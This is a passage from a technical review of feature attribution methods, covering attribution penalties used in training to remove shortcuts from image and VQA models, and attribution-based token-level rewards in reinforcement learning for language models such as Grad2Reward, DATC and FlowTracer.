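Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Complete and linear methods also work when the model is linear. In Sarpong and Commey's comparison, integrated gradients, expected gradients and relevance propagation are all complete and linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity.

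The most dependable alternative is to query the model repeatedly. If we know a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, enough random changes to a feature will reveal whether the model responds to it. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching the whole input.

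They also recommend methods that directly optimise for the user's question. Arora and colleagues present Matryoshka attribution as an example, because it learns a ranking from a loss that the user chooses. Adding a constant to all its scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so completeness doesn't constrain it and the theorem doesn't apply. The ranking may still be inaccurate for other purposes, because it is fitted to one loss and one way of replacing activations. A developer who cares about a different change would have to train the scores again or test that change directly.

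## Penalising a model's own attributions during training

Researchers have tested attribution penalties since 2017 as a way to steer models away from shortcuts such as the hospital marker. Most of this work is on image models, and it goes by names such as attribution priors, model guidance and explanation-guided learning. Each method adds a penalty to the task loss, equal to a weight λ times the distance between the model's attributions and a target. The methods differ in which attribution, target and distance they use. The target usually comes from a mask showing which parts of the input should matter.

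### The cost of differentiating an attribution

A training step requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. When the attribution is a gradient, computing this means differentiating twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the weights. Take f(x) = v · max(0, wx), with v = 2, w = 3 and x = 1. The input gradient is vw = 6, so a penalty equal to its square is 36. The derivative of that penalty is 2v²w = 24 for w and 2vw² = 36 for v. Standard software can compute this, but it has to keep the first backward pass in memory and differentiate through it. The derivative also doesn't capture the effect of switching a ReLU unit off, because the slope is constant until the unit becomes inactive.

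Integrated gradients multiplies the computation, since each attribution takes 20 to 300 gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, cite a case where training with it took up to 30 times as long as usual, even though the gradients passed through only part of the network. Expected gradients can use a single random sample per training step, which adds only one gradient, because the noise in the estimates averages out over many steps.

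A developer can also speed up training by penalising attributions to an intermediate layer instead of the input. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) found that guiding an intermediate layer improved the input-level maps about as much as guiding the input, and training ran 1.7 times as fast.

Erasure scores avoid the double differentiation. A leave-one-out score is the difference between the model's outputs with and without a feature, so ordinary backpropagation is enough, but each feature needs its own forward pass. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, reduced the computation by scoring only some of each example's features at each step.

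### Input-gradient penalties

The line of work began with Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For each example, their penalty is

λ Σ_d (m_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

where m_d is 1 for features that should not matter and 0 for the rest, and p_k is the probability of class k. They shrank the gradients of irrelevant features and left the relevant ones alone, because a relevant feature can properly have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary.

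Ross and colleagues report only that summing the log-probabilities over all the classes made results slightly more stable, but it also keeps the penalty active when the model is confident. With two classes and a logit difference z, the gradient of the sum is (1 − 2p)∇z. In the earlier X-ray example, p was 0.993 and the logit difference had a gradient of 3 at the marker, so the sum has a gradient of −2.96, compared with 0.02 for the log-probability of disease alone. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the penalty. However, the penalty vanishes at p = 0.5, however much the model relies on the marker.

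Ross and colleagues tried the penalty on three datasets with a known alternative to the intended rule:

- Small colour images followed two rules at once: the four corners matched, and three pixels at the top all differed. Unpenalised networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made them learn the other one, and 50 annotated images were enough if every training batch included some of them.
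- A medical dataset on breast cancer had four irrelevant columns about iris flowers added to it. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the iris columns were missing from the test data. The penalised network was almost equally accurate with and without them.
- In Decoy MNIST, each handwritten digit had a grey square in one corner. The square's shade matched the digit in training and was random in testing. Test accuracy was 55% without the penalty. With it, the network matched its accuracy on ordinary digits, which was 96%.

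In the last two tests, the researchers removed or randomised the shortcut and measured the effect on the model. These tests provide direct evidence that the penalty reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut, which a change in the attribution map alone would not.

Choosing the penalty weight λ is hard because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so using the shortcut raises validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size, though being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

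### Decomposition, priors without masks, and bounding boxes

A gradient penalty acts on each feature separately. To penalise combinations too, Rieger and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP) in *Interpretations are useful* (2019). Contextual decomposition splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the rest, and carries both parts forward to the output. CDEP then penalises the group's part of the output. The group can be a single feature or an interaction between several (*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, 2021). Rieger and colleagues report that CDEP removed bias and improved accuracy on several toy and real datasets, with less computation than earlier penalties. Erion and colleagues dispute the speed comparison, which they attribute to errors in how the CDEP experiments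 reimplemented expected gradients, and say that their own method is often faster.

Erion and colleagues also trained without a mask. Their priors describe how attributions should relate to each other: neighbouring pixels should have similar scores, related genes should have similar scores, or a few features should hold most of the total (sparsity). For images, the penalty is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels' scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it lowered accuracy from 93% to 85% but more than doubled accuracy when the test images were very noisy. The same penalty on plain gradients didn't give this robustness. When they limited the loss of ordinary accuracy to 1 percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest. They also report that the gene prior lowered error in predicting responses to cancer drugs, and that the sparsity prior improved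 mortality predictions from limited data. These results support attribution penalties as regularisation, but none of the three priors specifies which features are shortcuts.

Bounding boxes provide that information at less expense than exact outlines. Rao and colleagues compared four losses on two large photograph collections. The one they recommend, the energy loss, maximises

(positive attribution inside the box) / (all positive attribution)

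The energy loss lets the model use any part of the box, while some earlier losses pushed attribution to cover the whole box evenly, including any background in it. With boxes for only 25 images, 1% of the training set, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points and the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. With boxes enlarged by up to 50%, the energy loss worked almost as well, while a loss that encouraged even coverage did worse.

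In most configurations, better-placed attributions came with lower accuracy. Rao and colleagues point out that this is expected when the test images contain the same background cues as the training images. They therefore also used Waterbirds-100, in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. Again with boxes on 1% of the images, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. When the task was to name the background and the target was the area outside the box, accuracy on the same group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. This suggests that the method can favour either cue. However, the comparison doesn't include a run with the wrong region as the target, which would show how much of the gain comes from regularisation.

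### Correct targets and wrong ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran that control on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. If "two" is the usual answer to "how many" in training, guessing "two" will often fail in the test.

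Shrestha and colleagues tested two published penalties, HINT and SCR, which had both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. HINT trains a model so that the gradients of image regions follow the same order as human importance scores. SCR penalises a model when an unimportant region has a larger gradient than an important one. The gains stayed the same when they reversed the human scores, so that irrelevant regions became the target, and when they replaced the scores with random numbers.

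Their explanation is that the penalties interfere with fitting the training data, which helps reduce the model's reliance on misleading answer frequencies. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. A much simpler loss, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the examples, reached 48.9% test accuracy, between HINT's 48.2% and SCR's 49.1%. On a version of the dataset where the answer frequencies did not change, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

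Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran a similar check on images of digits and clothing with a misleading square in the corner. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in points, relative to a model trained without guidance. The "VisFIS" row gives accuracy on questions with a shifted answer distribution.

| Penalty and data | Correct targets | Random or arbitrary targets |
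|---|---|---|
| HINT, VQA-CPv2 | +8.1 | +8.0 |
| SCR, VQA-CPv2 | +9.0 | +9.0 |
| Input gradient, digits | +19.9 | +3.3 |
| GradCAM, digits | +18.5 | −4.2 |
| CDEP, digits | +18.2 | +17.8 |
| HINT, digits | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Input gradient, clothing | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| GradCAM, clothing | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| CDEP, clothing | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| VisFIS, synthetic scenes | +7.0 | −3.5 |

HINT needed correct targets on digits but not on VQA-CPv2, so the negative result depends partly on the dataset. On VQA-CPv2, almost anything that weakens the learned answer frequencies improves results. CDEP is more worrying because it gained nearly as much on digits with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so most of its gain there can't come from information about where the square is. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails the check.

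*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) gives another reason for the poor results on visual questions. These penalties assume that the image features contain the relevant object, but the features often don't match what is in the image. When Reich and Schultz corrected the evaluation for this mismatch, the methods became much more effective.

With VisFIS, Ying and colleagues tried to make the human targets matter. It adds four terms to the task loss. The sufficiency term trains the model to answer correctly when the unimportant regions are replaced, and the uncertainty term trains it to be unsure when the important regions are replaced. The other two terms are the only attribution penalties. Invariance penalises attribution on unimportant regions, and alignment increases the cosine similarity between the attributions and the human scores.

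On computer-generated scenes, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8% on ordinary questions and from 36.8% to 43.8% on questions with a shifted distribution. Random targets removed the gain. Ying and colleagues then randomised one term at a time:

| Randomised term | Accuracy on shifted questions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Sufficiency | 36.7% |
| Alignment | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty | 41.9% |
| Invariance | 44.2% |

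Invariance is the closest of the four to the penalty of Ross and colleagues. It performed no worse with random targets, so any benefit from it in this mixture probably comes from general regularisation. Alignment did depend on the human targets, and on its own it raised accuracy on shifted questions by 4.8 points.

Ying and colleagues also examined when plausible attributions go with correct predictions. Across 4 million predictions, a model was right about 90% of the time when the attribution was both highly plausible and highly faithful, and about 12.5% of the time when it was highly faithful but implausible. For unfaithful attributions, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a penalty helps only while the attribution describes the model. The researchers measured faithfulness with an erasure method instead of the gradients they had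 trained on, so the results don't show whether those gradients stayed faithful.

### Better maps without better generalisation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested penalties on real chest X-rays with a shortcut much like the hospital marker. In one dataset, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one hospital system, and the mask covered the edges of the image. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia cases in training were X-rayed from the same direction, and boxes marked the diseased areas. Both relationships were reversed in the test data.

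The study compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues with GradMask, which takes the gradient of the difference between the two logits and penalises it outside the mask. The study's own method, ActDiff, uses no attribution. It trains the network to have similar internal activations for an image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. In the simplest control, the network trained only on the shuffled copies.

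In the table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Overlap" measures how closely the highest-scoring pixels of the gradient map match the mask, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | Direction: AUC | Direction: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
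| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the direction shortcut, GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than chance. ActDiff had the best AUC, though its maps were slightly worse than the unguided model's. On the hospital shortcut, training on shuffled copies gave the best AUC but did not improve the maps. When Viviano and colleagues removed the direction shortcut from the training data, no method improved on the unguided model's AUC of 0.76, and ActDiff lowered it to 0.60.

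They suggest that a network can build a filter from features inside the mask and still apply it outside. The shortcut may also not be confined to one region. If one hospital's images have more contrast, the difference appears in the lungs as well as the shoulders, so no mask can separate it from the disease. In their artificial dataset, where the shortcut was a shape in a fixed corner, models with better maps did generalise better. The results on real X-rays are good evidence against judging a penalty by its maps, but because the overlap score measures plausibility, they don't directly show whether the penalised gradients became unfaithful.

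### Four questions about one dataset

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) report a comparison that separates these outcomes. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained models to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They then tested whether a model could do without the shortcut by using a match rate of 10%, which is chance with ten classes.

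They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They added the four VisFIS objectives one at a time and then together. The sufficiency objective trained the model on images that showed only the item, and the uncertainty objective trained it to be unsure when a disc covered the item. The invariance objective penalised the share of the gradient map outside the item, and the alignment objective increased the map's similarity to the item's outline.

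For each objective, they tried five values of λ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. This makes every gain look somewhat larger than a developer could expect on new data. They give detailed results for ResNet18 and report the same overall pattern for accuracy, reliance and plausibility in the transformer.

Sufficiency raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, while the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6. Sufficiency helped most with squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, because masking removes these without damaging the item. A tint also colours the item, so it survives masking. The attribution penalties compared better with sufficiency on tints, but their gains were still small. The benefits of the four objectives didn't add up when all were combined, and the combination often lowered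 accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked.

To measure what each model relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested it on the item alone and the shortcut alone, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A model that scores 60% on items and 90% on shortcuts has a difference of −30 points, so it relies more on the shortcut. Sufficiency shifted models towards the item most reliably, again for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment sometimes did too. The uncertainty objective sometimes lowered both accuracies, which is hard to count as an improvement.

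The attribution penalties did best on plausibility, raising the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 points on average. The improvement was clear in methods related to the penalised gradient, such as integrated gradients, but weaker and less consistent in occlusion (which covers parts of the image and measures the change), LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the image) and SHAP. If the models had fully changed what they relied on, occlusion attributions should have moved towards the item as well. The gap suggests that part of the 14 points came from reshaping gradients without an equal change in behaviour.

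**Faithfulness.** The last question was whether the attributions predicted the effect of altering pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels 5% at a time, starting once with the highest scores and once with the lowest, and recorded whether the model kept its original prediction. The score is

Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where M_i is 1 if the prediction survives step i with the highest scores removed first, L_i is the same with the lowest removed first, and n is the number of steps. A good attribution makes M fall early and L stay high.

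Invariance and alignment raised this faithfulness score for gradient-based maps in some ResNet18 settings, and more of the scores rose in the transformer. The study therefore doesn't show that an attribution penalty generally makes gradients unfaithful. Sufficiency lowered faithfulness most clearly. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, it improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. With the most predictive squares, the combined objective also improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the square and made the maps more plausible, but lowered faithfulness scores.

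### Why the faithfulness score fell

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the item more than it shifted the model. When a model relies heavily on the square, an accurate map highlights the square, and removing those pixels immediately changes the prediction. After training, the map highlights the item, but the model may still respond somewhat to the square. The map is then more plausible but less faithful.

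This can't be the whole explanation, because Sufficiency doesn't train on attributions, yet the scores fell even for occlusion and SHAP. Part of the cause may be how the score weights early steps. Suppose there are 20 steps, and removing the lowest-scoring pixels first doesn't change the prediction until the end. If the model uses only the square, removing the top 5% of pixels changes the prediction at the first step, and the score is about 5.5. If the model uses the whole item, the prediction might not change until step six even with a perfect ranking, and the score is about 1.8. The score can therefore fall because the model relies on more pixels, even when its attribution is as accurate as before.

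Training for sufficiency also exposes models to images in which large areas have a constant value, like those used in the test. However, replacing pixels with noise gave similar results, so exposure to the replacement value is probably not the main cause.

### Which attribution to put in the loss

Friedrich and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, using the same data with four different attributions in the penalty. The last three columns show the percentage score each method gave the misleading corner square in the digit images after training.

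| Attribution in the loss | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Gradient on square | GradCAM on square | LIME on square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Input gradient | 98.8% | 89.4% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| GradCAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |

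Without any square in the data, the accuracies were 98.8% and 89.1%, so the input-gradient penalty recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Penalising influence functions came close, but this required second derivatives, made training slow and needed clipping to keep the loss stable. The scores for the gradient and GradCAM each fell furthest when the penalty used that same method, and Friedrich and colleagues describe these low scores as overfitting to the attribution in the loss. On digits and clothing, the gradient's score of zero is probably about right, because a network that still relied on the square would have been less accurate when the square's shade was random.

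Their experiment on photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches, is less conclusive. A GradCAM penalty reduced the GradCAM score on the patches from 35.2 to 0.9, but the LIME score fell only from 63.6 to 34.7, and accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The network may have stopped using the patches, or it may have learned to use them in a way that GradCAM doesn't detect. Covering the patches and measuring the change in the output would help to distinguish these possibilities.

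The choice of attribution method made less difference on visual questions. With the full VisFIS objective, accuracy on development data was 72.6% with plain gradients, 72.4% with expected gradients and 71.9% with a keep-one-in score, which is computed by replacing everything except one region. The keep-one-in score was the most faithful method when Ying and colleagues tested attributions on finished models from the same dataset, so a method's faithfulness before the penalty was applied didn't predict how useful it was in the penalty. With alignment alone, expected gradients did best at 71.8%, while attention weights, plain gradients, SHAP and leave-one-out were all between 70.9% and 71.2%. Using up to 15 times as many passes for expected gradients slightly lowered accuracy.

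Rao and colleagues found similar results for GradCAM and gradient×input. Integrated gradients and the built-in explanations of B-cos networks placed more attribution inside the boxes, but each used a different architecture, so the attribution method may not be the cause of the difference.

Plain input gradients are therefore a reasonable first choice for removing a known shortcut, and expected gradients did better on smoothness. But these comparisons rank attributions by accuracy or agreement with a mask, so they don't show which ones stay faithful after training.

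### Where penalties removed a known shortcut

The successes have several things in common. In Decoy MNIST and the iris data, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance, and it occupied its own pixels or columns. The penalty covered those features on every example they annotated. The data also contained another rule that was enough to do the task, so the model could switch to it. The test broke the link between the shortcut and the label, which made the model's change in reliance visible.

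A penalty can remove a shortcut that a model has already learned. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on the misleading squares for 50 epochs before switching the penalty on. The networks recovered when the penalty used gradients or GradCAM, but not when it used influence functions or contextual decomposition.

Dembinsky and colleagues' coloured square meets the same conditions, yet attribution penalties helped much less there. One difference is that their invariance loss uses the share of attribution outside the item. Suppose the gradient has a size of 3 on both the square and the item, so the square's share is 50%. If training raises the item's gradient to 27, the square's share falls to 10%, although the model is just as sensitive to the square as before. Ross and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient itself, so raising the item's gradient doesn't reduce their penalty.

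The output being explained may matter too. VisFIS takes the gradient of a single logit, which, unlike the sum of log-probabilities, isn't protected against logit shifts. This can't be the only reason, because the sum of log-probabilities also failed on the X-rays. A third possibility is the shortcut itself. The shades in Decoy MNIST are only 25 grey levels apart, so a network that reads them has to respond steeply to small changes, and making its response flat at all ten shades would be hard. None of these studies tested the three explanations against each other.

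Altering the masked features may be a better use of the same annotations than penalising attributions. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), methods that made a model robust to changes in irrelevant features mostly matched or beat attribution penalties, and on two real datasets they raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by 3–10%. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone. These results agree with the study by Dembinsky and colleagues, where sufficiency performed strongly.

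All the main comparisons used small classifiers, image models or visual question answering, so they provide little evidence about large language models. For text, Ying and colleagues mention a hate speech detector that Kennedy and colleagues trained to have leave-one-out scores near zero for words that name social groups. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used their logit lens loss to train a model that generates text, but the loss acted on last-layer states that can't affect the answer.

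## Attributions and probe readings from a frozen model as rewards

Training with an attribution penalty changes the weights that produce the attributions. A frozen scorer avoids this because training updates a different model. Developers have started to use frozen scorers in reinforcement learning on text. A model called the policy writes responses, the scorer rates them, and training makes the policy more likely to write highly rated responses.

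### Why one reward per response is too coarse

The scorer usually gives one number for the whole response. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first two responses, including any mistakes, and lowers the probability of every token in the last two, including any correct steps.

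The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical solutions at about 500 tokens for school mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools can produce more than 100,000 tokens across dozens of turns, and if one bad tool call makes the task fail, every correct turn gets the same penalty as the bad call.

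Attribution can divide the reward among tokens. If the scorer is a neural network, one backward pass estimates how much each token contributed to the rating, and training can give a larger share to the tokens that contributed most.

A token's contribution to the rating can differ from the credit it deserves. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected reward between choosing a token and choosing an alternative, with the policy writing the rest of the response after each choice. Attribution keeps the rest of the response fixed. If a proof begins with "try induction", deleting those words from the finished proof may hardly change its rating, but without them the policy might have written a different proof that failed. This difference resembles the one between direct and total effects inside a network. So a perfectly faithful attribution of the rating can still assign credit badly, and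 an unfaithful one might happen to help.

### Grad2Reward

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient×input to a language model judge, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The judge reads a response and one criterion, such as whether the response tells the user to see a doctor, and outputs "True" or "False". Each criterion has a point value, which can be negative if the criterion describes a fault.

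When the judge outputs "True", the method takes the gradient of the log-probability of that verdict z with respect to each token's embedding e_t, and computes

b_t = e_t · ∇ log p_judge(z)

α_t = exp(b_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(b_k/τ)

r_t = α_t · r

where b_t is the attribution, α_t is the token's share, r is the number of points and τ is a temperature that controls how unequal the shares are. With τ = 1, attributions of 2, 0 and −1 give shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A criterion worth 5 points then gives the three tokens 4.2, 0.6 and 0.2 points. The third token counted against the verdict but still earns a small reward, because a softmax can't produce negative shares.

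Zhang and colleagues justify the attribution with a first-order expansion, in which the scores approximately add up to the change in the log-probability when all the embeddings are set to zero. Setting them all to zero is a very large change for an estimate based on the slope at one point, and it produces an input that did not occur in the judge's training.

Using the log-probability also makes the method divide the reward more evenly as the judge's confidence rises, even if one token is responsible for the verdict. For a two-way verdict with probability p, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. Suppose two tokens contribute 4 and 0 to the logit difference. At p = 0.5, the attributions are 2 and 0, and the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. At p = 0.99, the attributions are 0.04 and 0, and the shares are 0.51 and 0.49.

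Training compares each token's return, the sum of the rewards r_t from that token to the end of the response, with the average return over all tokens in the group. This favours early tokens. If four tokens each have a reward of 0.25, their returns are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.625. The first two tokens get a positive advantage and the last two a negative one, although all four have the same attribution. An improvement over GRPO could therefore come partly from favouring early tokens.

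The table shows simple averages over four benchmarks of medical and scientific questions. A larger model that was not used in training graded the responses. RuscaRL is a competing method that gives one reward per response and uses the criteria to guide what the policy tries.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | RuscaRL | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
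| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 59.7 |

Zhang and colleagues also used a second grader. Across both graders, Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons and RuscaRL in 20 of the 24. On the two medical benchmarks, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps to reach the same performance. A stronger judge, with 30 billion parameters, added little for the smallest policy, raising its mean from 44.6 to 45.3.

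### Three other ways to weight tokens

**Process-to-Token (P2T).** Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. They define a token's influence as the change in the step's rating when a null token replaces it, and estimate this as

I_i ≈ (e_i − e_null) · ∇R

This is attribution patching with a padding token as the replacement. The token's reward is

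R_i = R_step · (1 + η · |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|)

with η = 0.5, and training adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The adjustment is small for most tokens. In a step of 100 tokens with a rating of 0.8, the average token earns 0.804, and a token with a fifth of the total influence earns 0.88.

The formula discards the sign of the influence, so a token that lowered the rating of a good step still gets a bonus. This describes the reward model less accurately, but it worked better as a reward. When Wu and colleagues kept the sign, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. They suggest the cause may be an imbalance between positive and negative terms within a step.

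**Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC).** Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, object that influence on the rating is the wrong quantity. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the token that the policy sampled, so the useful question is whether that particular change would raise the reward. They carry the frozen reward model's gradient back through the policy's output probabilities to get g_t, the direction in logit space that raises the reward. They then take its dot product with k_t, the direction that makes the sampled token more likely:

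d_t = g_t · k_t

w_t = T · softmax(A · d_t / τ)

Here T is the number of tokens, the softmax runs over the response tokens, and each token's advantage becomes A · w_t. The weights average 1, and in the main experiments the weights that can vary stay between 0.25 and 4.

A case with two possible tokens shows how this differs from an attribution. Let p be the probability of the sampled token, D the gradient's estimate of how much it adds to the reward compared with the alternative, and σ the scale used to standardise rewards. Then

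d_t = 2p(1 − p)² · D / σ

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25 D/σ, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.0002 D/σ. A token that the policy was almost certain to choose gets almost no directional credit, however much it affects the reward model's score. This makes sense for training, since the update can barely make such a token more likely. But d_t mixes the reward model's attribution with the policy's uncertainty, so it shouldn't match the effect of removing the token from the text.

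**Attention flow.** Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, use attention weights instead of gradients. Their method, FlowTracer, averages the attention in the middle third of the layers and treats the tokens as a network of pipes, where W_ik is how much the later token k attends to token i. It first computes how much of each token's influence can reach the final answer, and then rescales the connections:

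h(i) = Σ_k W_ik · h(k)

W′_ik = W_ik · h(k) / h(i)

with h = 1 at the answer. Suppose one later token attends to token i with a weight of 0.6 but leads nowhere, and another attends with a weight of 0.2 and has h = 0.5. Then h(i) = 0.1, and all of token i's flow goes to the second token. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and multiplies the update by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens that carry the most.

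FlowTracer improves on attention rollout by accounting for where the answer is, but it still ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. It gets the attention from an extra forward pass between sampling and each update, apparently through the model being trained rather than a frozen one, so the attention can change during training.

### Random weights and other attributions

A higher task score could come from the attribution or from a side effect of unequal weights. The simplest control keeps the weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens. Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's weights within each response, and Dong and colleagues tested FlowTracer against boosting random tokens. The DATC rows give win rates against reference responses for Qwen3-14B-Base, and the FlowTracer rows give average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

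| Method and test | GRPO | Random or shuffled | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATC, AlpacaEval | 37.4 | 32.6 | 49.6 |
| DATC, Arena-Hard | 28.5 | 27.0 | 39.3 |
| FlowTracer, 4B model, short responses | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| FlowTracer, 4B model, long responses | 44.8 | 44.7 | 48.6 |
| FlowTracer, 8B model, short responses | 39.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| FlowTracer, 8B model, long responses | 50.3 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

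In both studies, the gain depends on which tokens get the weight. This is a better result than that of HINT and SCR on visual questions, where random targets worked as well as human ones. DATC also came first when seven people chose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts. It won 78, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and a method based on successive reward scores 4. However, its advantage over GRPO almost disappeared on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, which already followed instructions well. The AlpacaEval win rate for that model was 73.7% with DATC, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across three seeds, and 72.8% with GRPO.

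It is less clear what the right tokens have in common. Many of the tokens FlowTracer boosts are punctuation marks and line breaks. Dong and colleagues split the tokens of the 4B model's responses into structural delimiters and content words, and boosted the high-flow tokens of each group separately. Accuracy was 38.8% with delimiters alone and 37.6% with content words alone, compared with 39.4% for the full method and 37.1% for GRPO. Boosting delimiters alone therefore gave about three quarters of the gain. They didn't test a rule that boosts every delimiter regardless of attention, which would show how much the flow calculation adds.

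The size of the flow was also a poor guide to credit. When Dong and colleagues weighted tokens in proportion to their flow, accuracy fell to 28.7%, well below GRPO's. Raising the simple boost from a factor of 1.5 to 2 also lowered accuracy, to 33.3%.

DATC's weights depend partly on how uncertain the policy was, so some of its gain could come from concentrating on uncertain tokens. Hu and colleagues tested whether the direction of the reward gradient matters by keeping only the sizes of g_t and k_t. The AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.5%, below the 7.0% before reinforcement learning. This shows that the direction carries information, but because the size-only weights did harm, shuffled weights are a better stand-in for uninformative ones.

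Neither Grad2Reward nor P2T has a random or shuffled control. Zhang and colleagues compared gradient×embedding with two variants that measure the size of the gradient in different ways. They say both variants beat GRPO, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the scores from before training. Against GRPO's actual results, each variant scores higher on two benchmarks and lower on two. The mean scores are 41.3 and 41.9 for the two variants, 41.7 for GRPO and 44.6 for gradient×embedding.

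The correction makes the case for gradient×embedding somewhat stronger. Both variants use the same returns, with the same preference for early tokens, but gain nothing on average, so that preference alone probably doesn't explain Grad2Reward's improvement. The comparison isn't conclusive, because at the same temperature, the scale of the attributions affects how evenly the reward is divided. A run that divides the reward evenly between tokens would settle the question.

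Wu and colleagues show that adding the step ratings alone raises accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%, and that weighting the tokens raises it further to 53.8%. The result depends heavily on the replacement in the attribution:

| Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
| Zero embedding | 51.4% |
| Token that ends a turn | 50.3% |

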